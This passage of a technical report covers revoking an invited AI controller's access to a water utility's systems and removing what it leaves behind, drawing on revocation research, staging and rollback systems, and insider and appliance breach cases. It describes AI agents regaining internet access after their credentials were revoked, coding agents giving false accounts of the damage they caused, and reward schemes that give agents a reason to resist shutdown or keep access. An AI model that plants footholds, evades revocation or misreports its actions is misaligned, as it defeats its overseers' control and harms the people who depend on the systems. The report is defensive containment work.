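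The results for timeouts varied more. Microsoft's framework and both versions of LangGraph produced zombies, although Khan had to impose the deadline from outside on Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph, because neither has a built-in deadline for whole runs. LlamaIndex passed. The OpenAI kit did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient but safe. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and taken effect.

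Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that keeps long jobs going through crashes, and the problem remained. A cancelled job that sent no regular status signals, or heartbeats, still completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same job sent heartbeats, it stopped in time, because Temporal delivers cancellations through them. Temporal documents this behaviour, so it is not a bug, but a host has to find out whether the controller's jobs send heartbeats.

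Khan also found two public bug reports of the same kind, one about LangGraph and one about LlamaIndex, and treats them as evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen. An orphan or zombie is usually a single action that was already under way, so the harm to the utility would resemble the harm from a late request through a forwarder.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every effect before it happens and rejects any from a cancelled run. It blocked every orphan and zombie in the tests. Its guarantee holds only if every effect has to pass through it. Khan uses the operating system to enforce this for network traffic, but a tool could still act through shared files or memory unless the host restricts those separately.

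### Retiring a grant across several providers

SoundGate could stop a late write from the controller's own program, but it would not stop the cloud provider from starting a queued job whose writes bypass SoundGate. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure that covers several providers. Its goal is "root-scoped quiescence", meaning that one original grant, the root, can no longer cause any new effect at the places the host has chosen to protect. Work under other grants may continue, and effects that have already happened remain.

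Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can hold or pass on authority after the original program has gone. Tokens, queued messages, timers, sub-agents and reservations that await confirmation are all carriers. The procedure deals with them in this order:

1. **Cut.** The authorisation service marks the grant as retired in one durable step. It also freezes the list of providers to check and of messages still to account for. From then on nobody can issue or extend authority under the grant, but existing carriers keep what they have.
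2. **Fence.** Each place where an effect can happen, such as the schedule store, starts to reject every action that relies on the retired grant.
3. **Account for carriers.** Each provider shows that every carrier has finished, can no longer act, or has moved to a different grant. For an action that it accepted before the fence, the provider issues a signed receipt.
4. **Account for messages.** Every message sent from one provider to another before the cut must have exactly one recorded outcome.
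5. **Give a verdict.** A separate verifier checks the evidence and decides.

Some requests arrive while providers are putting up their fences. Each provider settles these from its own log, which shows whether it accepted the request before or after its fence, so there is no need to compare different companies' clocks. The message count in step 4 is necessary because two providers can accurately report empty queues and still miss a message. One may find its outgoing queue empty just before it sends the message, and the other may find its incoming queue empty just before the message arrives.

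The verdict is "quiescent" only if all the evidence is present and consistent. It is "not quiescent" if the verifier knows of a carrier that can still act, even when other evidence is missing. In every other case it is "indeterminate", and waiting or retrying never turns that into success.

If a provider offers no list of its jobs, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipts, a verifier can only return "indeterminate". The utility would receive the same replies whether the provider's queue was empty or still contained the two o'clock job, so declaring the grant either quiescent or not quiescent could be wrong. The same reasoning applies to the revocation records that stop at C3.

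Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with a worker process that had already scheduled an effect. Cancelling the worker produced an acknowledgement, but the effect still happened. It also happened after a cut without a fence. A cut followed by a fence prevented it, even after a restart and when another process was still using an old copy of the records. All 17 test cases ended as predicted. The tests ran locally and used harmless records in place of real effects, so they support the logic but don't show whether any actual cloud service could supply the evidence.

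There is also a proof that the procedure never wrongly declares a grant quiescent, but its premises are demanding. The list of providers and effects must be complete, nothing may bypass a fence, and the signed reports must be true. A compromised provider could pass every check while its job was still in the queue.

### Workers that serve more than one master

Revoking too much is also a risk. Suppose the utility has an agent that forecasts water demand. The utility's own planning software uses the agent every day, and the controller also uses it during the visit. If the utility revokes the controller's grant and everything below it, the planning software loses its forecasts.

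Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw the delegations as arrows in a graph *G*. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents with such a chain, then removing the arrow *e* should take authority away from exactly

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which is the set of agents whose every chain used that arrow. At the utility, one chain runs from the utility through the controller to the forecaster, and another through the planner to the forecaster. The controller has also started a test agent of its own. Removing the arrow from the utility to the controller leaves the controller and the test agent without authority, and the forecaster keeps working.

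A replay of 1,960 such removals from agent workflows included 320 in which a shared agent had a second authorisation. The VERA rule kept the agent running in all 320, while revoking the whole branch wrongly stopped it every time. A rule limited to one organisation failed to stop an agent in each of the 880 cases where authority crossed into another organisation. Liu, Yu and Jiang built the workflows themselves, so the counts show that both mistakes can happen but not how common they are.

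Software needs to calculate the effects of simultaneous revocations together. Suppose the utility removes the controller's and the planner's arrows to the forecaster at the same time. If its software calculates each removal separately, it will find each time that the other arrow still supports the forecaster, which will then keep running without authority. Combining separate results missed at least one agent that had lost its authority in roughly a fifth of about 40,000 random examples.

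The VERA rule accepts any properly signed chain, which a hostile controller could exploit. If it can get the planner to delegate work to the test agent during the visit, the test agent will have a second authorisation and keep its access after the controller's is revoked. The utility can guard against this by revoking every delegation made during the visit as one batch, then reapproving only those it wants.

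If the forecaster is kept, Zhu and Wang require each of the controller's unfinished tasks in it to switch explicitly to another valid grant. The switch needs a new decision to allow it and must not widen what the task may do. Otherwise the forecaster could carry out the controller's old request under the planner's authority. A task that needed both grants together stops. Neither method removes instructions that the controller left in the forecaster's memory.

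VERA determines who should lose authority and leaves other software to deliver the revocation. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for the delay by multiplying the request rate by the sum of the token lifetime and the propagation delay. With a lifetime of one hour and a delay of five minutes, an agent that sends one request a second could make 3,900 requests after its revocation.

### The job at two o'clock

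On the evening of the visit, the forwarders are closed, the controller's account is disabled, its program has exited, and its last token expires by 7:05 pm. At two, the cloud provider still starts the job and gives it a new token for the account that the utility's cloud jobs use. That account is allowed to write to the schedule store because the utility wanted its jobs to save their results. The job replaces the schedule that the engineers approved the evening before. No component has malfunctioned, and the controller may have meant well.

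Cancelling the job at six would probably have worked here, if someone had known about it. A fence at the schedule store works even if no one knows about the job, but the utility has to prepare for it before the visit. The utility gives the visit a number, sets up a separate cloud account for the visit's jobs, and has the forwarder that starts jobs attach the number to each of them. The store accepts writes from these jobs only while their visit is open.

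At six the utility retires the number at its authorisation service, so that no new job can get it, and closes it at the store. It waits for any write the store has already accepted to finish, and only then inspects the schedule. It also asks the cloud provider for a list of every job and timer in the visit's account. At two the job runs, uses some paid computing time and tries to save its schedule, but the store refuses the write. If the engineers had found the job on the list and wanted the test, they could have approved it under the utility's own grant, preferably with the right to report a result but not to change the schedule.

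The fence protects only the store. If the job could also send emails or start further jobs, the mail service and the cloud provider would need their own fences.

### Paths that nobody registered

Each of these methods relies on somebody compiling a complete list. Liu, Yu and Zhang's method needs every gateway, Khan's needs every route to an effect, Zhu and Wang's needs every provider and protected effect, and VERA needs every delegation. A missing entry raises no alarm. If the controller used its server login to set a timer there, or opened an account with a second cloud provider, no receipt would be overdue and the message counts would still balance. The utility could get a clean result that was correct for everything on its list but missed the timer or the account.

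The utility should therefore compile the list from records rather than from anyone's memory, least of all the controller's. It can block all network connections from the controller's machine except those to the utility's own forwarders, which then record every request to create a job or account. If all the visit's jobs are in one cloud account, the utility can close that account without first finding each job, provided that the cloud provider stops everything in a closed account.

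If the provider cannot confirm this, the verdict on the cloud account stays indeterminate. The utility can still protect the pumps by changing the schedule store's credentials and blocking all connections to it from the cloud. It will then have to manage without cloud jobs that save schedules directly until the provider can give that confirmation.

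## Cases in which access survived a clean-up

Court records and security advisories describe organisations that withdrew someone's access and wrongly believed they had removed all of it. Two of the cases concern employees, who resemble an invited controller because the organisation had given them access for its own purposes. Most of the others concern intruders in network equipment, who never had permission but whose victims also had to remove what they had left behind. These cases can't show how often clean-ups fail, because reports leave out most successful clean-ups and every foothold that nobody has found.

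### Davis Lu: revocation as a trigger

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he began to sabotage the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, its central user directory. The kill switch's name was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

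On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The kill switch activated automatically, affecting thousands of users around the world and causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

The company's normal step for a departing employee set off the damage. Any program that can check whether an account still works can react when it stops working. A program can also react to a forwarder that starts returning errors or a token that expires, so changing the method of revocation doesn't remove the risk.

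An honest controller could cause a milder version of this by accident. Suppose the water utility's controller sets the new pump schedule to load every morning through its own account, because it used that account for testing. When the utility disables the account, the schedule fails to load the next morning, leaving the pumps without one.

The utility could look for such surprises by copying the scheduling server to a machine with no connection to the pumps, disabling the controller's account there, and running the copy through several simulated days. This test should catch accidental surprises but may miss deliberate ones, because hostile code could detect that it is running in a copy or react only after a longer delay. The utility should also put the pumps under manual control before it revokes any access. It needs at least one administrator login that the controller could not have affected,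 since Lu's code locked out everyone, presumably including the people who had to repair the damage.

Even so, the risk of a trigger is seldom a good reason to leave the controller's access open during the final inspection.

### The Akhter brothers: one account left open

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were engineers at a company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identifies the company as Opexus. When the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction, it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

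The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

- **4:50 pm:** The company disables Sohaib's Windows account and his remote connection to its network.
- **4:55 pm:** Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected.
- **4:56 pm:** Muneeb blocks other users from changing a government agency's database, then deletes it.
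- **4:58 pm:** He deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security.
- **5:52 pm:** By now he has deleted about 96 databases.

This works out at one database every 35 seconds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* says the same deletions took longer, "several hours". On either account, the first deletion came within minutes of the dismissal. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that certain agencies permanently lost all the public-records requests they received between 14 and 18 February. A loss of only the last few days would fit a recovery from an older backup.

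Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 without identifying which brother it is for.

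The company cut off Sohaib in time to stop him, but it made the mistake of leaving a second person connected who had the same grievance and could act for both of them. A host should withdraw access at the same time from everyone who might act together, before it announces that the intervention is ending. For the utility, this means the controller, every other agent the controller started, and any other copy of the same model with access to the utility's systems.

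Short delays matter more when the party losing access works quickly. The Akhter deletions ended 62 minutes after the company disabled the first account, which is less than the 65 minutes of stale access in the earlier token example. The indictment also describes Muneeb asking an AI tool how to clear the system's logs, and an AI controller would probably not need to ask.

### Appliances that stayed compromised

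An appliance is a device sold as a unit with its software already installed, such as a firewall or a mail filter. The owner can install updates but often cannot examine the whole system. The control units on the utility's pumps are similar. Since 2023, clean-ups have failed on such equipment from four makers.

**Barracuda.** In May 2023 Barracuda Networks learned that intruders had been exploiting a flaw in its email security appliances since at least October 2022. It sent out a patch, then a script to contain the intrusion. On 6 June it told owners of affected appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Barracuda, found that the intruders had responded to the patch by altering their malware and adding new ways to keep their access. In August the FBI called the patches ineffective and reported that it was still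 seeing intrusions.

The intruders still had access when the clean-up began, so they could adapt to it. An incomplete clean-up can be worse than a short delay if it warns a capable opponent and leaves it time to act. Replacing the appliance avoided this problem because the owners no longer had to find everything the intruders had hidden.

**Ivanti.** Ivanti sells gateways through which employees connect to their organisation's network, and an integrity checker that looks for files on a gateway that have changed or should not be there. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries warned that intruders had evaded this checker. CISA had seen it miss compromises during investigations. CISA also found in laboratory tests that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway after a factory reset.

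Ivanti replied that it knew of no intruder who had kept access after the owner did a factory reset and installed Ivanti's updates. It also doubted that CISA's laboratory method would work on a gateway in use. The evidence that resets can fail is therefore weaker than the evidence that the checker can, because CISA had shown only in a laboratory that an intruder could survive a reset, while the checker had already failed in practice.

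A checker that depends on the device it examines is no more trustworthy than that device. An intruder that controls the software that reads the files can return the original contents to the checker and run something else. Measured boot is designed to avoid this by recording each component before it runs. For the same reason, the utility should not accept a clean report from a server that the controller administered unless evidence from outside the server supports it.

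In April 2025 Fortinet announced that an intruder had kept access to some of its firewalls after their owners had patched the flaws that first let the intruder in. Before the patch, the intruder had made a small change among the device's user files, and the patch did not remove it. The change let the intruder keep reading other files, possibly including the firewall's configuration, but not alter them. Fortinet released further updates that removed the change, and advised owners to treat their configurations as compromised.

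Patching a flaw does not remove what an intruder has already done with it. Read access alone could expose any passwords and keys in a firewall's configuration, so the owners also had to replace them, even though the intruder could no longer change anything on the device.

**Cisco.** The most recent case resembles Fortinet's but left the intruders with much more control. In September 2025 CISA ordered federal agencies to patch certain Cisco firewalls immediately, because intruders were exploiting two flaws in them. SecurityWeek reports that CISA recommended further measures that November. On 23 April 2026 CISA updated the order again, after finding a backdoor called FIRESTARTER on a federal agency's firewall.

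According to CISA, FIRESTARTER gives intruders remote control of a device, survives patches and restarts, and lets them return without exploiting the original flaws again. Cisco places the foothold in the operating system on which the firewall software runs, and confirms that it survives an upgrade to the versions Cisco released in September. CISA concluded that patching "did not necessarily remove an existing threat actor" (quoted in MeriTalk, 2026).

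According to CyberScoop, the discovery came from CISA's continuous monitoring, which picked up suspicious connections from the device, rather than from the firewall's own reports. Even if the backdoor could hide its activity inside the firewall, its messages still had to cross a network that other people were watching. The utility could likewise record all traffic to and from the scheduling server on separate equipment that the controller cannot reach. Traffic monitoring cannot detect a foothold that stays silent, so CISA also required agencies to submit snapshots of their firewalls' memory, which might reveal a backdoor that was not communicating at the time.

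### A test with AI agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure in a test environment rather than an invited intervention. In July 2026 the company revoked its AI agents' credentials and rebuilt a software service they had compromised, but by 8 July the agents had regained unintended internet access by another route. The rebuild had removed what the agents left behind, but the fresh copy of the service still had other flaws for them to find.

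### The cases compared

| Case | What the host revoked or repaired | What survived | How it came to light | What finally worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, 2019 | His user account | Code that reacted when the account closed | The code locked users out | Nothing in time to prevent the damage |
| Akhter brothers, 2025 | One brother's account and connection | The other brother's access | He deleted about 96 databases | Nothing in time, and some records were lost for good |
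| Barracuda, 2023 | The flaw that let the intruders in | Malware on the appliances | Investigators found continuing intrusions | Replacing the appliances |
| Ivanti, 2024 | The whole device, by factory reset in a laboratory | Possibly full control of the gateway | CISA's investigations and laboratory tests | Ivanti recommended its updates together with a reset |
| Fortinet, 2025 | The flaws that let the intruder in | The ability to read files | Fortinet's own investigation | Further updates, with new passwords and keys |
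| Cisco, 2026 | The flaws that let the intruders in | A backdoor beneath the firewall software | CISA monitored network connections | CISA ordered memory snapshots and new updates from Cisco |
| OpenAI test, 2026 | Agents' credentials, with a rebuilt service | The agents' ability to find another way out | A security alert on 19 July | Stopping the test runs |

The two employees did their damage within minutes of the revocation, and the company learned from the damage what it had missed. The intruders in the appliances wanted to keep their access, so they had reason to avoid visible effects. A hostile controller could act at once or stay hidden. The utility would have to be ready for trouble as soon as it revokes the grant, but an uneventful evening would be only weak evidence that no foothold remains.

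### The order of an eviction

Much of the advice security agencies have published on removing an intruder concerns the order of the steps. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), by agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists common mistakes, including repairing machines before saving the evidence on them and resetting passwords too early. An intruder probably has several credentials and may be able to create more, so resetting only the known ones warns the intruder without shutting it out. The agencies also advise defenders not to discuss the response on the affected network, where the intruder may be reading their messages.

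In 2021 CISA set out a fuller, three-phase sequence for organisations affected by the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders had reached many networks through a tampered software update. Defenders first find out how far the intruder has spread and prepare the network. They then remove the intruder from all their own machines and cloud accounts in one coordinated operation, and finally check that the removal worked. CISA warned that the operation would mean disconnecting the organisation's network from the internet for three to five days.

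This advice to wait seems to conflict with the Akhter case, where a delay of minutes was too long. But the agencies were writing for defenders who do not yet know where the intruder is. A host that has invited a controller knows when the visit will end and which rights it granted. It can do the slow preparation before the visit and then cut everything off at once. At the utility, the order would be:

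1. **Prepare.** Before the visit, the utility records the reference state, sets up logs that the controller cannot alter, and agrees on a way for staff to communicate that the controller cannot read.
2. **Make the pumps safe.** Shortly before six o'clock, operators take manual control.
3. **Cut every route together.** The utility closes the forwarders, the accounts, the visit's cloud jobs and the access of any agents that the controller started. It also disconnects the scheduling server from the network.
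4. **Save the evidence.** Staff copy the server's disk and memory before anyone restarts or repairs it, because a restart would erase what was in memory.
5. **Remove what is left.** The utility rebuilds or replaces whatever the controller could have altered.
6. **Replace the secrets.** Staff create new passwords and keys on a clean machine. If they did this before step 5, a foothold on the server might capture the new ones.
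7. **Reconnect and watch.** The server returns to service while separate equipment records its traffic.

Some evidence will change between steps 3 and 4, because a program may erase itself when it loses its connection. The utility could copy the memory before cutting the connection, but the controller would still have access and might notice the copying. For a server that controls pumps, cutting first is better, since losing some evidence does less harm than letting a hostile controller act on what it has noticed.

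A suspicion that arises midway through the visit is harder to handle. The utility may not yet know what the controller has changed, which puts it in nearly the same position as the defenders the agencies wrote for. If it waits to learn more, the controller can keep making changes, but if it acts at once, it may miss a foothold and reveal its suspicion. The utility can reduce the risk of acting early by first blocking writes at the schedule store, which protects the pumps while staff investigate the rest.

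Nobody has a firm rule for how long the last step should continue. CISA announced the Cisco backdoor seven months after the patches, so a first week without suspicious activity would be weak evidence that the utility's server is clean.

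## Telling requested changes from hidden ones

A repair is meant to last, so the utility has to keep the changes it wants and remove the rest. It cannot judge the visit by whether its systems look the way they did before, and wanted and unwanted changes may be in the same file. A single change can also serve two purposes. For example, if the new schedule needs an account that can read tank levels, anyone who gains access to that account can read them too.

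### The change manifest

The utility writes the first part of the manifest before it lets the controller in. Nobody knows yet what the fault is, so this part lists where the utility expects changes rather than the exact edits. It expects them in places such as the scheduling code and its settings. The manifest also lists where it expects none, such as the pumps' control units and the logs, and the kinds of change that always need a separate decision, including new accounts, new scheduled jobs and anything that switches off a check.

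During the visit, the controller proposes an entry for each lasting change. An engineer accepts, narrows or rejects each one before the controller leaves, while it can still explain what it did. The controller doesn't need write access to answer questions, so the utility can close the forwarders first. The entry for the tank-level account might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | A new account on the sensor database |
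| Reason | The new schedule needs current tank levels |
| What it permits | Reading tank levels, from the scheduling server only |
| How to undo it | Delete the account, and the pumps return to fixed running times |
| Owner | The duty engineer for pumping |
| Expiry | 31 March, unless the owner renews it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents use into five levels of reversibility. In its experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. To keep the "how to undo it" field usable, the utility should therefore save the old version when it approves an entry. If the change affects software that loads at start-up, the utility also has to update its boot records.

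The manifest is a list of approvals, and the utility needs a separate record of what actually changed. A hostile controller would simply leave its foothold out of the entries it proposes. The utility gets its own list by comparing its systems with the reference state, then matches the two. Each change falls into one of three groups:

- **Approved and narrow.** The change is on the manifest and gives no more power than its purpose requires. The utility keeps it.
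- **Approved but too broad.** The change is on the manifest, but it permits more than the repair needs, such as an account that can also alter the sensor readings. The utility narrows it or replaces it.
- **Unlisted.** The change is on the systems but not on the manifest. The utility finds out what made it, then removes it or approves it as a new entry.

Most unlisted changes will be harmless, because logs grow and staff keep working during the visit. Changes that go beyond the request are harder to deal with, because somebody has already agreed to them. An engineer may have accepted "fix the input check" without realising that the controller had deleted the check. The deletion does not count as approved, because the engineer did not know about it.

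### Holding changes apart until the host accepts them

The comparison is much easier if the controller's changes have not yet taken effect. Under staging, the controller works on what looks like the real system, but the computer stores the changes separately until the host either commits them, which applies them to the real system, or discards them.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, then built a staging system called YoloFS. In 207 of the reports, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack, and 42% of those 207 involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. When a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40% were wholly or partly permanent.

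Many existing safeguards inspect the text of a command before it runs. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does nothing about a Python program that deletes them another way. YoloFS works in the filesystem, underneath all of these commands:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS makes the change to a copy in a separate store.
2. The agent sees the changed version from then on, while the original stays as it was.
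3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, altered or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Returning to a snapshot does not erase the record of the abandoned changes. This would help the utility, which may want to know that the controller created an account and then removed it.

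Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent detected and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job: a script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and a tool for fixing settings reset them. These changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test included no human users and doesn't show how often they would have done so.

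The figure of eight in 11 is weak evidence about a hostile controller, which would have no reason to undo its own foothold. The agent in the test was trying to help, the harm came from the commands it ran, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code. Staging itself would still work against a hostile controller, as long as the controller could not take over the operating system's kernel, where YoloFS runs. The three damaging changes that the agent accepted are closer to the utility's problem, because each looked like something the task might require.

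The utility could stage the scheduling code and its settings for the whole visit, test the staged version against past demand, and commit it only after the engineers have checked the manifest. The staging system's own record would then list every file the controller changed.

### Effects that rollback cannot reach

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) rolls an agent's workspace back to an earlier state in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. It restores the files and the memory of running programs together, because a program may malfunction if its memory includes deleted files or lacks existing ones.

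But all such systems are limited in what they can undo. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long tasks that lets an agent go back to an earlier point when it gets stuck. The system restores the agent's context and the files in its workspace, and gives the agent a note on what it learned from the failed attempt. It cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere. If a controller working at the utility rewound every file, any email it had sent would still have been sent, and it would still have the information in its notes.

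One remedy is a compensating action, which makes up for an effect that nobody can reverse. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, suggests that if an agent has rented a computer from a cloud provider, the rollback should also include telling the provider to shut it down. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where someone has compensated for an effect but an outside consequence of it remains. For example, if the controller tells a neighbouring utility to expect less water and then withdraws the message, the neighbour may already have closed a valve.

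Holding such effects back until the host commits is safer. *Atomix* (2026) tested this with a workflow that sent email and then had to stop for one of five reasons. Compensation let the unwanted email out for four of the five reasons, while holding the email at a gate let none out in 500 trials. When the email tool was deliberately mislabelled as reversible, the gate did not act and 60% of the emails got out. The method therefore depends on correct labels, which are hard to get. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings disagreed with the labels supplied with the tools in 118 of 481 cases. Of the 148 ratings that a reviewer with an AI assistant approved, only 75 matched the draft.

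*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services should accept an identifier for each task, pass it on to any other service they call, and be able to reverse everything done under it. The visit number that the utility attaches to its cloud jobs is similar, but it doesn't provide a way to undo changes. Most outside services were not built to work as the paper proposes, so for now the utility should hold back emails and orders wherever it can, and record in the manifest any it releases as changes it cannot undo.

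### Undoing one change and keeping later ones

Staging helps only if the utility finds the foothold before committing the changes. If it finds an unlisted account three weeks later, engineers will have edited the same files, and restoring an earlier copy would destroy their work.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, built a system called Retro for this situation. While a computer runs, Retro saves copies of its files from time to time and records an *action history graph*. The graph's points are files and running programs. Its links show which program read or changed which file, in what order, and with what data. In the example that Kim and colleagues use, an attacker called Eve adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. An administrator later adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. The repair runs as follows:

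1. The administrator identifies Eve's change as the unwanted action and restarts the computer.
2. Retro restores a copy of the password file from before the change, and replaces Eve's action in the history with one that writes nothing.
3. Retro looks for later actions that used the file. The command that added Alice did, and its input is now different, so Retro runs it again. The file now contains Alice's account without Eve's.
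4. Alice's login also used the file, but it depended only on her own line, which is the same as before. Retro leaves the login alone.
5. Retro does the same for anything that the repeated actions changed, and stops when every remaining action has an equivalent input to the one it had originally.

Small details can complicate this. Computers give each account a number, and with Eve's account gone, repeating the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different number. Retro would then have had to repeat everything Alice did, so Kim and colleagues added a special rule to keep the old number.

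In tests by Kim and colleagues, Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks. Six repairs needed no help from a person, and in two the user only had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker. In the other two, someone had to redo work by hand. In one of these, the attacker had replaced the program that handles logins, so every later login depended on the attack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that redoing all those logins would be impractical on a real system.

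Recording everything made the computer 35 to 127% slower and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The low figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, and the high ones from heavy workloads such as continually rebuilding the Linux kernel or serving small files at full speed. A spare processor core removed nearly all the slowdown for the website. Even at the highest rate, a six-hour visit would produce less than 40 GB. But Retro can repeat the work staff do after the visit only if it records that work too. If the utility kept recording for seven months, the time between the patches and the announcement of the Cisco backdoor, the logs would take up about 0.8 to 32 TB.

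Retro also assumes that the attacker has not altered the kernel or the logs, and that someone can identify the unwanted action. A more important limit for an invited intervention is that Retro can rerun a program on the same computer, but not the actions of someone connecting from outside. If the controller planted a key in the second hour and used it to finish the repair in the fourth, Retro could remove the key but could not rerun the controller's repair, which engineers would have to check or redo themselves.

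Several systems have since extended the idea. Kim (2014), in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, describes Warp, which repairs web applications, and Aire, which follows an attack from one web service to another. A third system, Poirot, uses the patch for a newly discovered flaw to find past requests that exploited the flaw. More recent work applies the idea to AI agents. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces the later steps that relied on a faulty memory, keeps those with independent support, and repeats the affected work that matters for the answer. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) returns to a point before an agent received a piece of information, then replays what followed without that information.

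### Which state to compare with

To match changes against a manifest, the utility must decide what counts as a change. It could compare its systems at six o'clock with how they were at noon, when the visit began, or with how they would have been at six if the controller had never come.

AI safety researchers have studied this choice as part of the side-effects problem: how to train an agent to do a task without disturbing everything else. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward,

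reward for the task − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s′*),

where *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets how much this matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), added the example of the open door. Each baseline can encourage a different mistake, and each mistake has a likely counterpart at the utility.

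| Baseline | Mistake in the example | Similar mistake at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it | The controller reverses an edit that an engineer made that afternoon |
| The state if the agent had done nothing at all | The agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back | The controller restores the faulty schedule once the repair has passed its test |
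| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves the house door open, and the wind breaks a vase | The controller leaves a test account open |

The example of the vase on the belt shows most clearly what can go wrong with "put everything back". The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can reduce its penalty by breaking it. Comparing only with the previous step removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized only once for each action. But in the door example, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing it afterward.

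Researchers use "offsetting" to mean an agent undoing the effects of its own earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues say that whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task. An agent that opened a door only to get to the shop should close it, but an agent whose task was to move a vase should not put it back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, since it would keep earning rewards after finishing. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

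The problem is easier in an invited intervention because the host can list which effects are part of the task. The controller should leave those effects in place and remove its temporary accounts and files. Lindner and colleagues' objection still applies to how the utility rewards the controller. If the controller earned credit for every week the pumps ran well, it would have a reason to keep its access.

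The measure *d* matters as well. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability,

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s′*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0),

where *R*(*s*, *x*) is between 0 and 1 and shows how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. The penalty grows as the agent loses the ability to reach states that it could have reached from the baseline. This works well for broken vases and badly for footholds. A second key on the server lets the controller reach more states, so by itself it adds nothing to the penalty. In one test that compared the agent with doing nothing, versions that counted only losses disabled an off switch, while versions that also counted gains left it alone. A host checking for footholds should likewise look for new abilities as well as damage.

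The utility needs both baselines: the actual state at noon and an estimate of the state at six o'clock had the AI not been in control. Comparing files with their noon versions is simple, but the differences include staff edits, which the utility has to subtract using its own logs. Tank levels change all day, so comparing them with noon would be pointless. Instead, the utility can run the old schedule in a simulator with the afternoon's real demand and compare the actual levels with the result. Chance events make this less exact. Krakovna and colleagues want the comparison to use the chance events that actually occurred, but say it is unclear how to do so outside a simulation.

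The simulated afternoon shows what the controller changed but not whether the result is good. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be disastrous in a task that needs constant control, such as driving. The old schedule ran pumps at the wrong times, so the utility should not treat the tank levels that schedule would have produced as a target.

### Changes that serve two purposes

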